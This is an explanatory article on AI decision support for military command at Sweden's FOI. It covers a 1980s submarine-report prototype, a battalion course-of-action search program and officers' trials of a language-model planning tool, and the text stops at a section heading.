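# AI decision support for military command: research at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI)

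## What is FOI, and what is decision support for commanders?

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut, FOI) is a government agency under Sweden's Ministry of Defence. According to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI)*, its task is research, development of methods and technology, and inquiries for the "total defence", the Swedish term for military and civil defence together. One of its research areas is how software, including artificial intelligence (AI), can help military commanders and their staff officers understand a situation, plan and choose what to do. This work dates back to the 1980s, before the agency had its present name.

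The government created FOI in 2001 by merging the National Defence Research Institute (Försvarets forskningsanstalt, FOA) with an aeronautical research institute. In 2019 FOI had 983 employees, mostly civilians, and a budget of about 1.25 billion kronor. The ministry provides a large part of the money, and the rest comes from other agencies, the EU and some private customers. The Swedish Armed Forces are the most important customer for AI in command, and because they are also the eventual user, they have a large say in what FOI studies. They commissioned, for example, the language-model planning tool described in Nordic Defence Sector's *AI can support military planning*.

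Dalberg's *Providing Innovation for Technology Superiority*, a presentation of the agency, lists "Decision Support Systems and Information Fusion" as one of FOI's research areas, next to electronic warfare and underwater technology. Information fusion means combining reports from many sources into one picture. The Division of Cyber Defence and C2 (command and control) Technology handles the AI side of this work. Johan Schubert is its research director for AI, according to *Johan Schubert*, a staff profile from KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He joined FOA in 1987, near the start of this research, and helped build the prototype described below.

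### A battalion receives an order

Command and control is how a commander and staff direct forces. It includes understanding the situation, planning, deciding, giving orders and following up. In an invented example, a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers or more, receives an order at six in the evening from the brigade above it. The battalion must hold a river crossing until noon the next day so that other units can get away.

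The commander works through this with a staff, the officers who gather information, prepare plans and write orders on the commander's behalf. One keeps track of the enemy, another of the battalion's own companies, and another of fuel and ammunition. The staff have perhaps two hours to read the brigade's order, work out what the enemy will probably do, and decide how the battalion could respond. Swedish officers have a planning method for such deadlines, called Planning under Time Pressure (Planering under tidspress, PUT).

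A course of action is one possible way of carrying out the task, stated so that the staff can compare it with others. The battalion might place all its companies along the near bank, which covers every ford but leaves nobody in reserve. Or it might keep a thin screen at the water and hold two companies back for a counter-attack, which risks losing the crossing for an hour. The commander picks one, the staff turn it into orders, and during the night they check whether events still match the plan.

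A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, assessments or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *Decision Support Systems*, a summary of work for the German Army, Tolk (2010) uses it mainly for tools that develop and analyse alternative courses of action during operations, for commanders of brigades and larger formations. Much of what FOI has built would fall outside that description.

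The broad definition covers several very different jobs. At the river, a scout, a drone and a villager all report armoured vehicles to the east. Software could weigh those reports to estimate how many columns there are and which reports describe the same one. It could predict outcomes, for instance by simulating the defence of the near bank many times and counting the losses. It could propose actions by searching through possible moves for those that turn out well, as FOI's software for battalions does. It could also handle text, such as finding the paragraph about blowing the bridge in a long brigade order or drafting the battalion's own order.

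These jobs go wrong in different ways. Weighing reports fails when the reports are less independent than they look. A prediction fails when the real enemy behaves differently from the simulated one, and the error carries over to any moves a program proposes based on that prediction. A text tool can misstate the order, and the officer then uses the time saved on reading to check the tool's work. Evidence that software does one job well is therefore weak evidence that it does the others well. In an article on AI in command for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues instead divide the field into the stages of data sensing, processing, sensemaking and decision support. Weighing reports would probably count as sensemaking in their scheme.

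### Advice to a commander and weapons that act

Decision support differs from a weapon that acts by itself. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that chose a target and bombed it, using a map that a human had drawn. That person's work came before the drone chose its target, whereas with decision support a person decides after the software gives its output and before anyone acts on it. If a program recommends shelling a wood on the far bank, the guns do not fire until someone with authority gives the order.

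How much that difference matters depends on whether the person really decides. In the Swedish Defence University's *How AI can improve military decision support* (2025), Peter Bovet Emanuel, who had just defended a thesis on AI in military targeting, says the dominant view is that humans remain in control and make the final decisions, and that his research challenges this view. One reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. An officer with two minutes and a single recommendation on the screen keeps the formal authority but may have little real control over the decision.

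### Dezzy: weighing reports about submarines

Sweden spent much of the 1980s looking for foreign submarines in its own waters. FOA ran a three-year project on submarine defence that produced Dezzy, a demonstration prototype for analysing intelligence on foreign underwater activity. In *Beslutsstödssystemet Dezzy*, Bergsten, Schubert and Svensson describe the problem as a stream of uncertain reports arriving at a reporting centre, some of them sensor signals and others sightings by people. Each report has a time, a place and a grade for how much the centre trusts it, and some also give a submarine type, speed or heading.

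Ideally, an analyst would learn how many intruders there are and the type, position, speed and mission of each. Bergsten and colleagues thought it would be very hard to learn all of this, so they limited Dezzy to the number of submarines, their positions and the routes they had taken. Dezzy weighed reports and did a little prediction, but it did not recommend where to send a ship or drop a depth charge.

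For the weighing, FOA chose evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. It differs from ordinary probability mainly in how it treats ignorance. Suppose the centre gives a report of a submarine the weight 0.6. If this were a probability, the remaining 0.4 would go to "no submarine". In evidence theory it goes to neither side, because the centre has no evidence against a submarine. Every hypothesis therefore gets two numbers. The lower, its support, is the weight of the evidence for it. The upper, its possibility, is the degree to which the evidence does not contradict it. With this one report, "submarine present" has support 0.6 and possibility 1.

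Now a second, independent report arrives with weight 0.5. There are four cases:

- both reports are good: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- only the first is good: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- only the second is good: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- neither tells the centre anything: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

In every case but the last, at least one good report supports a submarine, so the combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. For any number of reports with weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the combined support is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, and the possibility stays at 1 because no report counts against a submarine.

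The multiplication is valid only if the possible sources of error in the two reports are independent. Suppose both reports trace back to one man on a jetty, who rang the police and then told a neighbour, who rang the navy. If he mistook a floating log for a periscope, both reports are worthless. The support should be at most 0.6, because 0.8 counts his one sighting twice. Further repetition inflates the result even more, and five copies of a 0.6 report give 0.99. Bergsten and colleagues call independence a very important condition and give the example of two signals from the same sensor within a short time. The formula has no term for a shared origin, so somebody has to find the duplicates before applying it.

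One of Dezzy's functions was especially exposed to this. Its purpose was to judge when an incident had begun, meaning the point at which false alarms could no longer explain all the reports. The analyst marked a rectangle on the map and a period of time, and the program applied the formula to the reports inside. But the function used only reports, and each report can only raise the figure. Twenty poor reports, with a weight of 0.1 each, give 0.88. That may be fair if the reports are independent, but not if half of them come from people who had read the same newspaper story about a periscope.

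### Evidence against, and what the analyst did with it

Dezzy's other functions also used evidence against a hypothesis. To judge whether two reports could describe the same submarine, the program found the shortest route between the two positions around islands and shallows and calculated the speed the submarine would have needed. A speed near the maximum for foreign submarines counted against linking the reports, as did a mismatch in heading or type, or a sensor along the route that had detected nothing.

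The same two reports show how this works. Assume there is only one submarine, and that the time between the reports is so short that the evidence against a trip from the first place to the second has weight 0.8. Both reports are good with weight 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the total then falls on a contradiction: the submarine was in both places and could not have been. The combination rule throws that share away and divides everything else by the remaining 0.76. Four explanations are left:

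| Explanation | Support | Possibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The submarine went from the first place to the second | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| It was at the first place; the second report is false | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| It was at the second place; the first report is false | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Both reports are false | 0 | 0.26 |

The ranking is clear but the intervals are wide, which seems right for two mediocre reports. Dezzy also showed the analyst the discarded share, here 24%, as a measure of conflict. A high value gives the analyst reason to recheck the assumptions, starting with the assumption that there is only one submarine.

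To estimate positions, the program divided the sea into squares of 500 by 500 metres. It put each report's weight in the square where the observer had placed the submarine, then spread the weight to neighbouring squares over time, except across water that was too shallow. The weight dropped sharply where it reached a sensor that had given no signal. The analyst saw a coloured map that faded as the reports aged, and could run the map forward to a later hour.

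Bergsten and colleagues intended analysts to combine these hypotheses with their own knowledge of tactics, and to test them by declaring a report false or changing the submarine type and seeing how the explanation changed. The prototype had no quick way to find out which reports a given result mostly depended on, and they described adding one as urgent. Later FOI researchers make a similar demand under the name explainable AI, which refers to methods meant to show people why a system gave a particular output.

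They concluded that evidence calculation was useful for analysing submarine intelligence, "at least" in peacetime scenarios with many observations, but that some of the problems needed much more work before the method had practical use. Users would also have to build up theoretical knowledge and experience before it could matter much. They based these conclusions on a prototype that ran on simulated incidents generated by a second program. This work shows that the calculations can be done and that the results look sensible. They did not compare analysts working with and without Dezzy, so it does not show whether the system improved anyone's judgement.

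### From evidence theory to machine learning

By 2018 FOI was running a project called "AI for decision support and cognitive systems", funded by the Armed Forces' research and development programme. The technique of interest had changed to deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, a paper from the project by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues, including Schubert, deals mainly with this technique. It mentions command and control as a possible use, but its detailed cases are maritime surveillance, mine hunting and cyber security.

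Svenmarck and colleagues see three main obstacles. The first is that a person can't follow the calculations of a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters in the way that a patient analyst could redo Dezzy's sums on paper. The second is that deep learning needs a great many training examples, while Dezzy needed none, and armed forces have mostly collected their data for other purposes, such as debriefing. They suggest that existing military simulators could generate some of the missing data, but warn that systems trained on artificial images may do poorly on real ones. The third is deliberate deception. They show a picture of a minivan, altered too slightly for a person to notice, that an image-recognition network classifies as a Siberian husky, and they found no defence that fully solves the problem. An enemy could have fed Dezzy false sightings too, but an analyst could at least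 have read those sightings and doubted them.

*Remissvar gällande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), FOI's most recent general statement on AI policy, mentions neither command nor decision support. It is the agency's formal reply to the roadmap of the Swedish government's AI Commission. The agency complains that the Commission overlooked FOI's work altogether, and it advises against the Commission's plan for a new AI safety authority. It wants the government instead to strengthen the research that FOI already does and give FOI the leading role in coordinating work on AI in security-critical activities, with support from the Armed Forces and other agencies.

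That proposal bears indirectly on command, because it concerns who would judge whether such tools are safe to use. In the same reply, FOI objects to letting a body that does research itself manage the proposed research fund. It does not raise the similar concern that FOI itself builds planning tools for the Armed Forces and would also lead the work on the safety of AI in settings like theirs.

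## How does FOI's software propose courses of action during a battle?

One of FOI's planning tools works out where a mechanised battalion, one with tanks and armoured infantry, should put its platoons to stop an attack. The program, described in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), generates thousands of placements, simulates the battle that would follow from each, and shows the commander the ones that went best. Unlike Dezzy, which only estimated where submarines were, it recommends what to do. It is meant for use during the battle, with new advice as the situation changes.

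### Too many plans to try them all

Simulating every possible plan to find the best one could take years. If a commander has four companies with five options each, and has to choose for all of them at three points in the battle, that makes twelve choices with five options each, or 5¹² = 244,140,625 plans. At one second per plan, a computer would need almost eight years to simulate them all.

FOI met the same problem in a project that started in 2008 and dealt with whole operations, not single battles. In *Modelling a Simulation-Based Decision Support System for Effects-Based Planning*, Moradi and Schubert describe a plan as a path through a tree. Each level of the tree is an action, such as securing a transport corridor, and each branch is one way of doing it. The program continues from the branch that has so far come closest to the result the commander wants, and returns to an earlier branch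 when the current one gets worse.

Asadi and Schubert (2013), in *A Stochastic Discrete Event Simulator for Effects-Based Planning*, tested a planning program on a scenario from Swedish staff exercises, set in the fictional country of Bogaland. The scenario had 40 actors, some friendly and some hostile, each with 15 characteristics rated from 0 to 3. The program added up how far every characteristic was from its target, giving a total distance between 0 and 1,800. Of the 2.1 × 10²³ possible plans, it evaluated 10,000 in just under three days.

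The program found the best plans within the first few hundred. Either the search was efficient or it settled too early on one part of the tree. Asadi and Schubert acknowledge one possible cause of settling too early, which is that the program saved memory by keeping only the 10,000 most promising paths and so could lose a plan that starts badly and ends well. The closest plan was still about 792 from the goal, which they did not consider satisfying. The actors' reactions also depended heavily on rules that experts had written, so the ranking reflected how well a plan did against those experts' idea of Bogaland.

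Much of the project dealt with how to use thousands of simulated plans. Schubert, Moradi and colleagues (2015), in *Simulation-based decision support for evaluating operational plans*, describe a tool that shows planners which of a plan's 43 actions influence the outcome most, and which limits the operation cannot cross without risking drastic failure. Schubert and Linderhed studied how to learn such limits in *Learning boundaries on military operational plans from simulation data* (2011) and a 2013 sequel. In the original design by Moradi and Schubert, the program first groups plans with similar content and consequences. A support vector machine, a method that separates two classes of examples with as wide a gap as possible, then finds the line between the groups. Intelligence officers can watch for signs that events are about to cross it. The 2025 program keeps the grouping but does not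 look for limits.

### Placing platoons on Rådmansö

The newer program works on a much smaller problem. Its map has 14 "boxes" (areas where a fight could take place) along the roads of Rådmansö, a peninsula near the Swedish town of Norrtälje. An enemy battalion ("red") of 13 armoured infantry platoons and three tank platoons drives west through them. The defender ("blue") has between one and 16 platoons. A course of action is at first a choice of box for each blue platoon. With 16 platoons there are up to 14¹⁶ placements, about 2 × 10¹⁸.

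The program starts with 256 of these. They come from a Latin hypercube, a statistical design that spreads the examples over the whole range of possibilities and keeps the platoons' positions nearly uncorrelated with one another. The program simulates and ranks all 256, then makes new placements out of old ones. The best placement is 256 times as likely as the worst to serve as raw material. There are two methods:

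- In 40% of cases the program takes one placement and moves one randomly chosen platoon to another box, most likely a nearby one.
- In the other 60% it uses a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on breeding. Usually it takes two placements and, for each platoon, tosses a coin to decide which of the two supplies the box. One time in twenty it moves a random platoon in a single placement to a random box instead.

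The program simulates each new placement, adds it to the pool and removes the worst one there. As the pool improves, new placements are built from better ones. The program processes twelve placements at a time on twelve processor cores, so those in the same batch can't build on each other. It stops when 17 batches in a row add nothing new to the best 40. With ten platoons, it stops after about 4,500 of 289 billion possible placements.

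### How the program decides a fight

Blue's platoons start outside the boxes, drive to their destinations at 30 km/h and wait. If a platoon runs into red on the way, the program removes the platoon and penalizes the plan heavily. Red's platoons pass through empty boxes and fight in occupied ones.

To predict the result, the program gives every platoon a combat value, on a scale where a full-strength armoured battalion is 1. A blue infantry platoon has 0.0625 and a red one 0.041. Arrival times determine the type of fight, for instance whether blue has had time to prepare its defence. The program then looks up the losses in a table from the US Army school at Fort Leavenworth.

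Suppose blue has prepared its position before an equally strong red force attacks. The table gives losses of 15% for blue and 40% for red, leaving 85% and 60%. Blue is now 1.4 times as strong as red, and interpolating between the table's columns for 1:1 and 2:1 gives further losses of about 13% and 50%. Blue continues with 74% of its original strength, while red is down to 30%, the level at which the program counts a unit as eliminated. Schubert and colleagues leave chance, terrain and weather out of the calculation, so a defender on a wooded ridge loses as much as one in an open field.

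The quality of the advice is limited by the table, which has at least one odd entry. When blue has a prepared position and twice red's strength, red loses 65% in a round, but when blue has three times red's strength, red loses only 30%. Blue loses 10% in both cases. By the same arithmetic, the stronger defender needs three rounds to eliminate red and the weaker one needs two, so a commander who reinforces the position loses more of the force in winning. The table also covers the same fight with blue attacking and red defending, and there an attacker with half the defender's strength loses 20%, not 65%.

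Schubert and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy, which could be a misprint or a quirk of an old manual. It matters more here than in a table that officers look up by hand, because a search through thousands of placements tends to move those that benefit from such quirks to the top of the ranking.

The software uses a second table to work out how long a fight lasts, which affects whether reinforcements arrive in time. The table lists how many kilometres a day an attacker advances against different kinds of resistance. An armoured division of about the same strength as a well-prepared defender advances two kilometres a day, so a fight across a box one kilometre long would last twelve hours. The table gives rates for whole divisions and includes a column for horse cavalry. It is far from clear that these rates apply to a fight between a few platoons.

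When blue wins a fight, the program looks for the survivors' best next move. It divides them into random groups, sends each group to a random box and simulates what follows, up to 40 times for each surviving platoon. It then continues with the version that turned out best. An opening placement therefore rates higher if it leaves good moves open. These ratings are slightly too high, because the program chooses a move after the outcomes of all the options are known, while a commander has to choose beforehand.

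### What counts as a good outcome

At the end of each simulation the program calculates a score from the combat values of red (R) and blue (B), and a lower score is better:

score = R_end + 0.2 × (B_start − B_end) − 0.1 × (R_start − R_end)

The first term is the red strength that could break through, the second is blue's losses and the third is red's. Schubert and colleagues give them priority in that order. The starting values are the same for every placement, so they drop out of the comparison and leave

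score = 1.1 × R_end − 0.2 × B_end

The third aim largely overlaps with the first, because any red strength that blue destroys can't break through. The extra term only raises the weight on red strength from 1 to 1.1. The formula also weights red strength 5.5 times as heavily as blue strength, rather than giving absolute priority to preventing breakthroughs. Losing a whole blue infantry platoon is therefore worthwhile if it stops slightly more than a quarter of a red one. A commander whose battalion has to fight again the next day might want a different ratio.

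Schubert and colleagues interpret a score below zero as a victory in which blue halts red, but the score can also be negative when some red units get through. For example, it would be negative if one fresh red infantry platoon got through and blue ended with four intact infantry platoons.

### What the simulations found

Blue needs at least seven platoons, six of infantry and one of tanks, to stop red's sixteen. The best plan sends one infantry platoon to box 8 to delay the attack, five to box 12 for the main defence, and the tanks to box 14. Blue wins although its total combat value is about 0.45 against red's 0.77, probably in large part because the loss table favours a prepared defender.

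With only seven platoons, the computer could test every placement to find out how close this plan is to the true best. The six infantry platoons are interchangeable in the simulation, so only about 380,000 placements differ. At the speed of the ten-platoon runs, roughly ten placements a second, testing them all would take about eleven hours. Schubert and colleagues report no such check, but they ran the search repeatedly and measured how much the best score varied.

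With ten platoons, a search took about seven and a half minutes on average (456 seconds). That is quick for a staff with two hours to plan, but a vehicle at 30 km/h covers almost four kilometres during the search. The program can therefore show its best plan so far at any moment. It finds a winning plan fairly early with ten platoons. With seven, the battle is closer, few placements win, and early results vary a lot between runs, so an officer who stops the search early is more likely to see a losing plan when a winning one exists.

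To get new advice during the battle, the staff would update positions and losses and run the search again. But the reported runs all start from the opening position, and it is not yet known whether partial results from one search can speed up the next.

### An enemy who keeps to the timetable

Red follows the same roads in every simulation, however badly the fighting goes. Its routes and timing come from FOI's 2003 demonstration for the Armed Forces, in which software combined scattered sensor observations to work out where an enemy battalion was as it crossed Rådmansö. The 2025 program uses the battalion's true movements from the old simulation's logs, so it doesn't have to estimate where the enemy is.

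The winning plan is therefore the best one the search could find against a single enemy plan that blue knows in advance. Five of blue's seven platoons wait in box 12 because that is where red will come. A real red commander who lost platoons in box 8 might switch roads or wait for artillery, and most of the defence would then be in the wrong place. This seems a more serious weakness than the loss table, which FOI could correct, because modelling an enemy who reacts would require a different kind of simulation.

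In the older design, Moradi and Schubert wanted to run each plan against many possible courses of events, including other actors' reactions. They also proposed judging a plan by the worst score among the plans that closely resemble it, instead of by its own score. That rule would give a low score to a placement that wins only when every platoon is in exactly the right box. The 2025 program ranks placements by their own scores, although it also calculates the best and worst result within each group of similar ones.

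### Do the alternatives really differ?

The program forms these groups so that the commander has something to choose from. With a single recommendation, the commander can only accept or reject it, and Schubert and colleagues worry that in the worst case this would lead commanders to ignore the system. A list of the ten best plans would hardly help, because many of them would be near copies. So the program measures how far apart two plans are:

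distance = 1 − (1 − d/n) × (1 − v)

Here n is the number of blue platoons, d is how many of them are in different boxes in the two plans, and v is the difference in score as a share of the full range of scores. If two seven-platoon plans have equal scores and differ in the position of one platoon, the distance between them is 1/7, or about 0.14. If no platoon is in the same box in both plans, the distance is 1. Plans that are close enough go into the same group, and the commander sees the best plan from each group.

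In the seven-platoon case, this produced 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning plan, so the commander effectively had to choose between those two. The ten-platoon case produced 44 groups, and more of them contained a winning plan. The display also shows the average placement in each group, but a commander can't always use it as an order because it may not be a whole number of platoons, such as 4.57 infantry platoons in box 12.

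The alternatives also all consist of driving to a box and waiting for the enemy. The program can't suggest blowing up a bridge, laying mines or shelling a road. It can find different places to fight, but an officer might well regard two of its groups as the same plan with small changes.

No officers took part in the evaluation, so it can't settle that point. Schubert and colleagues compared the program's plans with one another, not with a staff's plans, and used the same simulation to find and grade them. They conclude that decision support during a ground battle is feasible. The results support this on computing time but don't show that the advice is good. They leave for later research how officers and the program should interact, how best to display the groups, and whether an offline study could evaluate the results by other methods. Such a study could begin without officers, by running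 the recommended placements against a red force that takes other roads, with a corrected loss table, and counting how many still win.

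## What happened when Swedish officers planned with a language model?

FOI tested another of its planning tools with 71 people at two Swedish military schools. The tool uses a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft or summarise documents. FOI designed it to follow Planning under Time Pressure (PUT), the Swedish method for short deadlines, so its value depends partly on what a staff has to do under that method.

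### Why Sweden wanted a faster method

Peter Thunholm, an army lieutenant colonel and psychologist, developed PUT as a doctoral project at the Swedish National Defence College. The army's existing planning method, set out in a 1995 regulation, had 21 steps before anyone wrote an order. *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (Thunholm, 2000) describes how officers in training spent most of their effort on one stage. They worked out at least two things the enemy might do and three detailed courses of action for their own side, each running to the end of the battle. Then they compared the three and recommended one to the commander.

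Thunholm thought this took too long and used the time badly. Each side in a battle reacts to the other, so three detailed descriptions of how it will go are hard to get right, and the staff rushed their study of the situation to write them. Research on experienced officers, much of it by the American psychologist Gary Klein, had found that they instead study the situation closely, recognise it as a type they know, think of one response and play it through in their heads. Thunholm (2006) wrote in *The Planning Under Time pressure model* that officers seldom followed the official methods outside military schools, and so had no useful method for real planning.

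Klein and a colleague had already turned these findings into a faster planning method. Thunholm built on it but thought it relied too much on recognition, because few officers have fought in enough battles to recognise a new situation from experience. In the lecture slides *Beslutsprocesser i tidskritiska tillämpningar*, he says the method also did nothing to counter functional fixation (seeing only the usual use of a thing) or groupthink (when a group stops questioning its own ideas). He wanted PUT to be quick and still make officers question their first idea.

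### From the brigade's order to the battalion's

PUT asks what the unit must achieve, how it could do so, and how it shall do so. A battalion that has to hold a river crossing until noon would go through eight steps:

1. The commander works out what the battalion must be able to do, such as stop tanks at every ford until noon, before thinking about which company goes where. The staff draw the goal on a map overlay, check it with the brigade and send it to the company commanders, who can start their own planning.
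2. The staff assess the terrain, the civilians, their own units and the enemy's options. They try to fit all the information into one story, and look for assumptions they have made without noticing.
3. The commander and staff sketch rough solutions with a few pen strokes each, without yet judging whether they would work.
4. They list what success depends on. "Surprise" is too general, so they tie it to a place and time, for instance a counter-attack from the wood before dawn.
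5. They develop a plan, normally only one, in enough detail to turn it into orders.
6. They play the plan against at least one enemy response, and preferably several, and fix what goes wrong.
7. The commander decides.
8. The staff write orders for the first stage only. Meanwhile they prepare decisions that will probably come later, such as when to release the reserve.

Several of these steps include a check against fixed ideas. In step 1, a small separate group can interpret the mission without seeing the commander's interpretation. In step 6, someone who did not help write the plan plays the enemy, and another officer can be assigned to question the plan. The staff may return to an earlier step at any time, but Thunholm warns against starting a later one too soon, because that tends to settle the solution early.

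These checks are also among the first things a staff drops when time is short, so a staff under extreme pressure has the least protection against its own first idea. Thunholm lets a rushed staff do without the separate group, keep the success factors in their heads and reduce the war game to thinking aloud. "Quick PUT", the shorter version Thunholm presented in 2006, leaves out the rough sketches in step 3.

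Thunholm defends developing a single plan, though this might also seem an odd way to prevent fixation. He argues that commanders nearly always choose the option they thought of first, so developing others takes time and rarely changes the decision. Schubert and colleagues instead designed the battalion software to offer several distinct plans. Software makes alternatives much quicker to develop, which weakens the argument about time but doesn't change the tendency to choose the first idea.

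### Faster planning, and more confidence than the plans deserved

Thunholm tested PUT against the 1995 method in two experiments. Officers using PUT reached a decision significantly faster. On a measure of decision quality that Thunholm calls objective, the two methods did not differ on average in the first experiment, and PUT did better in the second. The officers rated PUT at 5.1 as a method for realistic conditions and the 1995 method at 2.7.

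The early results in Thunholm's slides suggest that officers' opinions may be an unreliable guide to the quality of their decisions. Officers judged their decisions to be significantly better when they had used PUT, although the objective measure showed no difference. They had found the method pleasant and quick, which apparently led them to rate the plans more highly.

About 90% of the officers also made up their minds before the method's decision step. A language model can suggest a plan within seconds, so its suggestion may arrive just as many officers are settling on one.

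### FOI's tool and the two studies

Nordic Defence Sector describes the tool as a language model that FOI developed for military use, but also reports that the work used commercial language models. FOI most likely adapted existing models to PUT rather than training one from scratch. The outlet does not name the models or date the tests, so it is hard to judge how far the results apply to newer models.

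The first study took place in Halmstad, at the training programme for specialist officers, who roughly correspond to non-commissioned officers in other armies. The second took place in Skövde, during the Army Tactical Course at the Combat Arms School. The researchers observed and surveyed the participants and interviewed them in focus groups.

Nordic Defence Sector gives the total number of participants, 71, but not the number from each school, and it does not describe the planning tasks. It reports the answers as what "many" or "several" participants thought, so a complaint from ten people could look much the same as one from fifty. Readers also can't tell whether the students in Halmstad had different problems from those in Skövde. This matters because someone still learning to plan may struggle with the tool for different reasons than an officer on a tactics course.

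### Useful for text, but slow to check

Many participants had high expectations of the tool, and it met some of them. It was most useful for quickly searching and summarising long texts such as orders, manuals and regulations. In PUT, this would help mainly with understanding the mission and assessing the situation. At the river, an officer could ask what the regulations require before engineers blow up the bridge.

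Several participants also used it as a sounding board for ideas. This is a little surprising, because Thunholm thought computers could easily support work that strains an officer's memory but would have trouble with creative steps that are partly unconscious and depend on feeling. The participants' comments suggest that a language model can help with those steps too, at least by giving officers something to react to.

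A language model might even restore some of the checks that PUT leaves out under pressure. A staff with no officer to spare could ask the model to find the weakest point in the plan. An American brigade did something like this during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie describe how their brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write awkward questions and took them to a staff meeting. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Under PUT, those questions should come from someone who had not helped write the plan, so a model that had already drafted half of it seems a poor choice.

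Participants in FOI's studies had trouble writing good instructions for the tool. FOI recommends training, which would probably help, but a battalion staff with two hours to plan has little time to rephrase a question until the answer is useful.

Many of them also felt that checking the answers took too long. The time needed must depend a great deal on what the officer asks for. If the tool points to a paragraph about the bridge, the officer can read it in a few seconds. But an officer who asks for a summary of the whole order can find out that it leaves out a task only by reading the order.

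The American captains' tools made the kinds of errors an officer has to look for. They got unit names wrong, reversed the sequence of map lines that units use to coordinate their movement, and invented names for control measures that did not exist in the original order. Some travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The text was fluent and correctly formatted, so its style gave no hint of where the errors were. The section chiefs caught them because they treated everything from the tools as unchecked.

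### The trouble with maps

FOI's tool struggled to analyse maps and interpret images. This limitation is especially serious for PUT because officers do so much of the work on a map. They draw the goal as an overlay and sketch their first ideas, and Thunholm recommends graphic orders because they are quicker and clearer. A tool that handles only text can find the brigade's paragraph about the fords but may not be able to tell which ones a company could reach by midnight.

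Zackarias Alenljung, a research engineer at FOI, told Nordic Defence Sector that future tools need to be part of a digital command system with access to battlefield sensor data. This could avoid much of the problem, because if the command system already stores the position of every unit and road as coordinates, ordinary software can calculate distances and travel times and pass them to the language model as text. FOI's battalion software handles positions and roads this way, so it never has to interpret a picture of a map.

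Another military tool, the generative AI system Donovan, has had similar trouble. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, a US Army War College commentary that uses Donovan as a case study, describes its lack of computational and geospatial reasoning (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025). Two tools are weak evidence about language models in general. FOI has also published an overview of multimodal models, which combine text, images and sound. In Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI highlights AI's opportunities and challenges*, the FOI researcher Edward Tjörnhammar calls these models promising for complex environments such as the battlefield, though they still need a lot of resources. The map result is best read as a finding about the tool FOI tested, with the models it used at the time. The test would be fairly easy to repeat with a newer model and the same maps.

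### Sending plans to a company's servers

FOI's researchers also warn that commercial language models carry risks for confidentiality and data security. Companies usually run these models on their own servers, so whatever an officer types leaves the headquarters. An order contains positions, times and intentions, but even a short question can reveal plans. An officer who asks how long it takes to prepare a particular bridge for demolition reveals which bridge the battalion may blow up.

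The risk is easy to overlook at a school, where the orders are normally invented. The American brigade likewise used its tools in an unclassified exercise with working network connections, and the captains doubt that the same arrangement would work in war. It could expose classified information, and an enemy could cut the connection, so a staff that depended on the tool would lose it in the middle of planning. The captains want models that run on the army's own equipment, at headquarters or in the field.

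Such a model would keep the text inside the headquarters, but the armed forces would still have to control which documents each officer could see through it. It might also not be the model FOI tested. If so, the results on searching, summarising and maps would need to be checked again, because a smaller model that fits on a vehicle could well do worse.

### What the participants' opinions can show

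Surveys and focus groups are a good way to find out where people get stuck. If many officers can't write useful instructions, designers can learn that they need to fix this without running a controlled experiment. Observation can also show what officers may not report, such as whether they check the answers.

It is much harder to learn from these methods whether the tool improves planning. Nordic Defence Sector mentions no group that planned without the tool and no outside experts who graded the plans. Officers may have liked the tool but written worse plans with it, or complained about checking but still finished sooner than they would have without it. Thunholm's first experiment found a similar mismatch, as officers thought their decisions had improved when the objective measure showed no change.

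FOI could model a better test on his experiments. It could give officers the same order, let half of them use the tool, time both groups, and have experienced officers grade the plans without knowing who had used it. With 71 people, such a test could probably detect a large difference, though not a small one. Detecting a difference would be harder if the officers planned in teams, because 71 people make only about a dozen staffs of six.

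### Why higher headquarters may gain more

FOI concludes that language models can already support tactical planning, particularly at higher levels of command, where there is a lot of information. This fits what the participants found most useful. A company commander may receive a few pages and a map, while a brigade or division has to combine long orders with reports from many kinds of units. Thunholm cites figures showing that the number of military specialities in a German division grew from about 40 in 1939 to about 900 in the mid-1980s.

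The American exercise provides some supporting evidence from one brigade. Its staff sent a warning order, which tells subordinate units to start preparing, within an hour of getting the division's order. Later the plans officer talked through the operation at a map for twenty minutes, and thirty minutes after that a tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. Each complete order took about 23 hours, which leaves far more time for checking than a battalion has with a two-hour deadline. The captains developed courses of action by hand, without AI. They introduced the tools themselves and had no comparison group, so their claim to have beaten the usual pace is not an independent measurement.

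However, FOI's conclusion fits awkwardly with PUT, the planning method it built its tool around. In *Rethinking Military Planning for Modern Warfare*, the Swedish army staff officer Wallin (2024) writes that PUT is used mainly at lower tactical levels, although Thunholm intended it primarily for brigades and divisions. Wallin wants higher levels to use it again because he thinks the more elaborate Swedish and NATO methods are too slow for a war between equals. He also wants commanders to lead planning by thinking aloud with a few advisers, which is close to what the American plans officer did before the software wrote it down.

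If the army followed Wallin's advice, FOI's tool would already suit the method used at the levels where the tool seems most useful. Otherwise FOI would have to adapt the tool to the other methods, and an experiment in Norway suggests that adapting it could matter a good deal.

### The Swedish–Norwegian experiment

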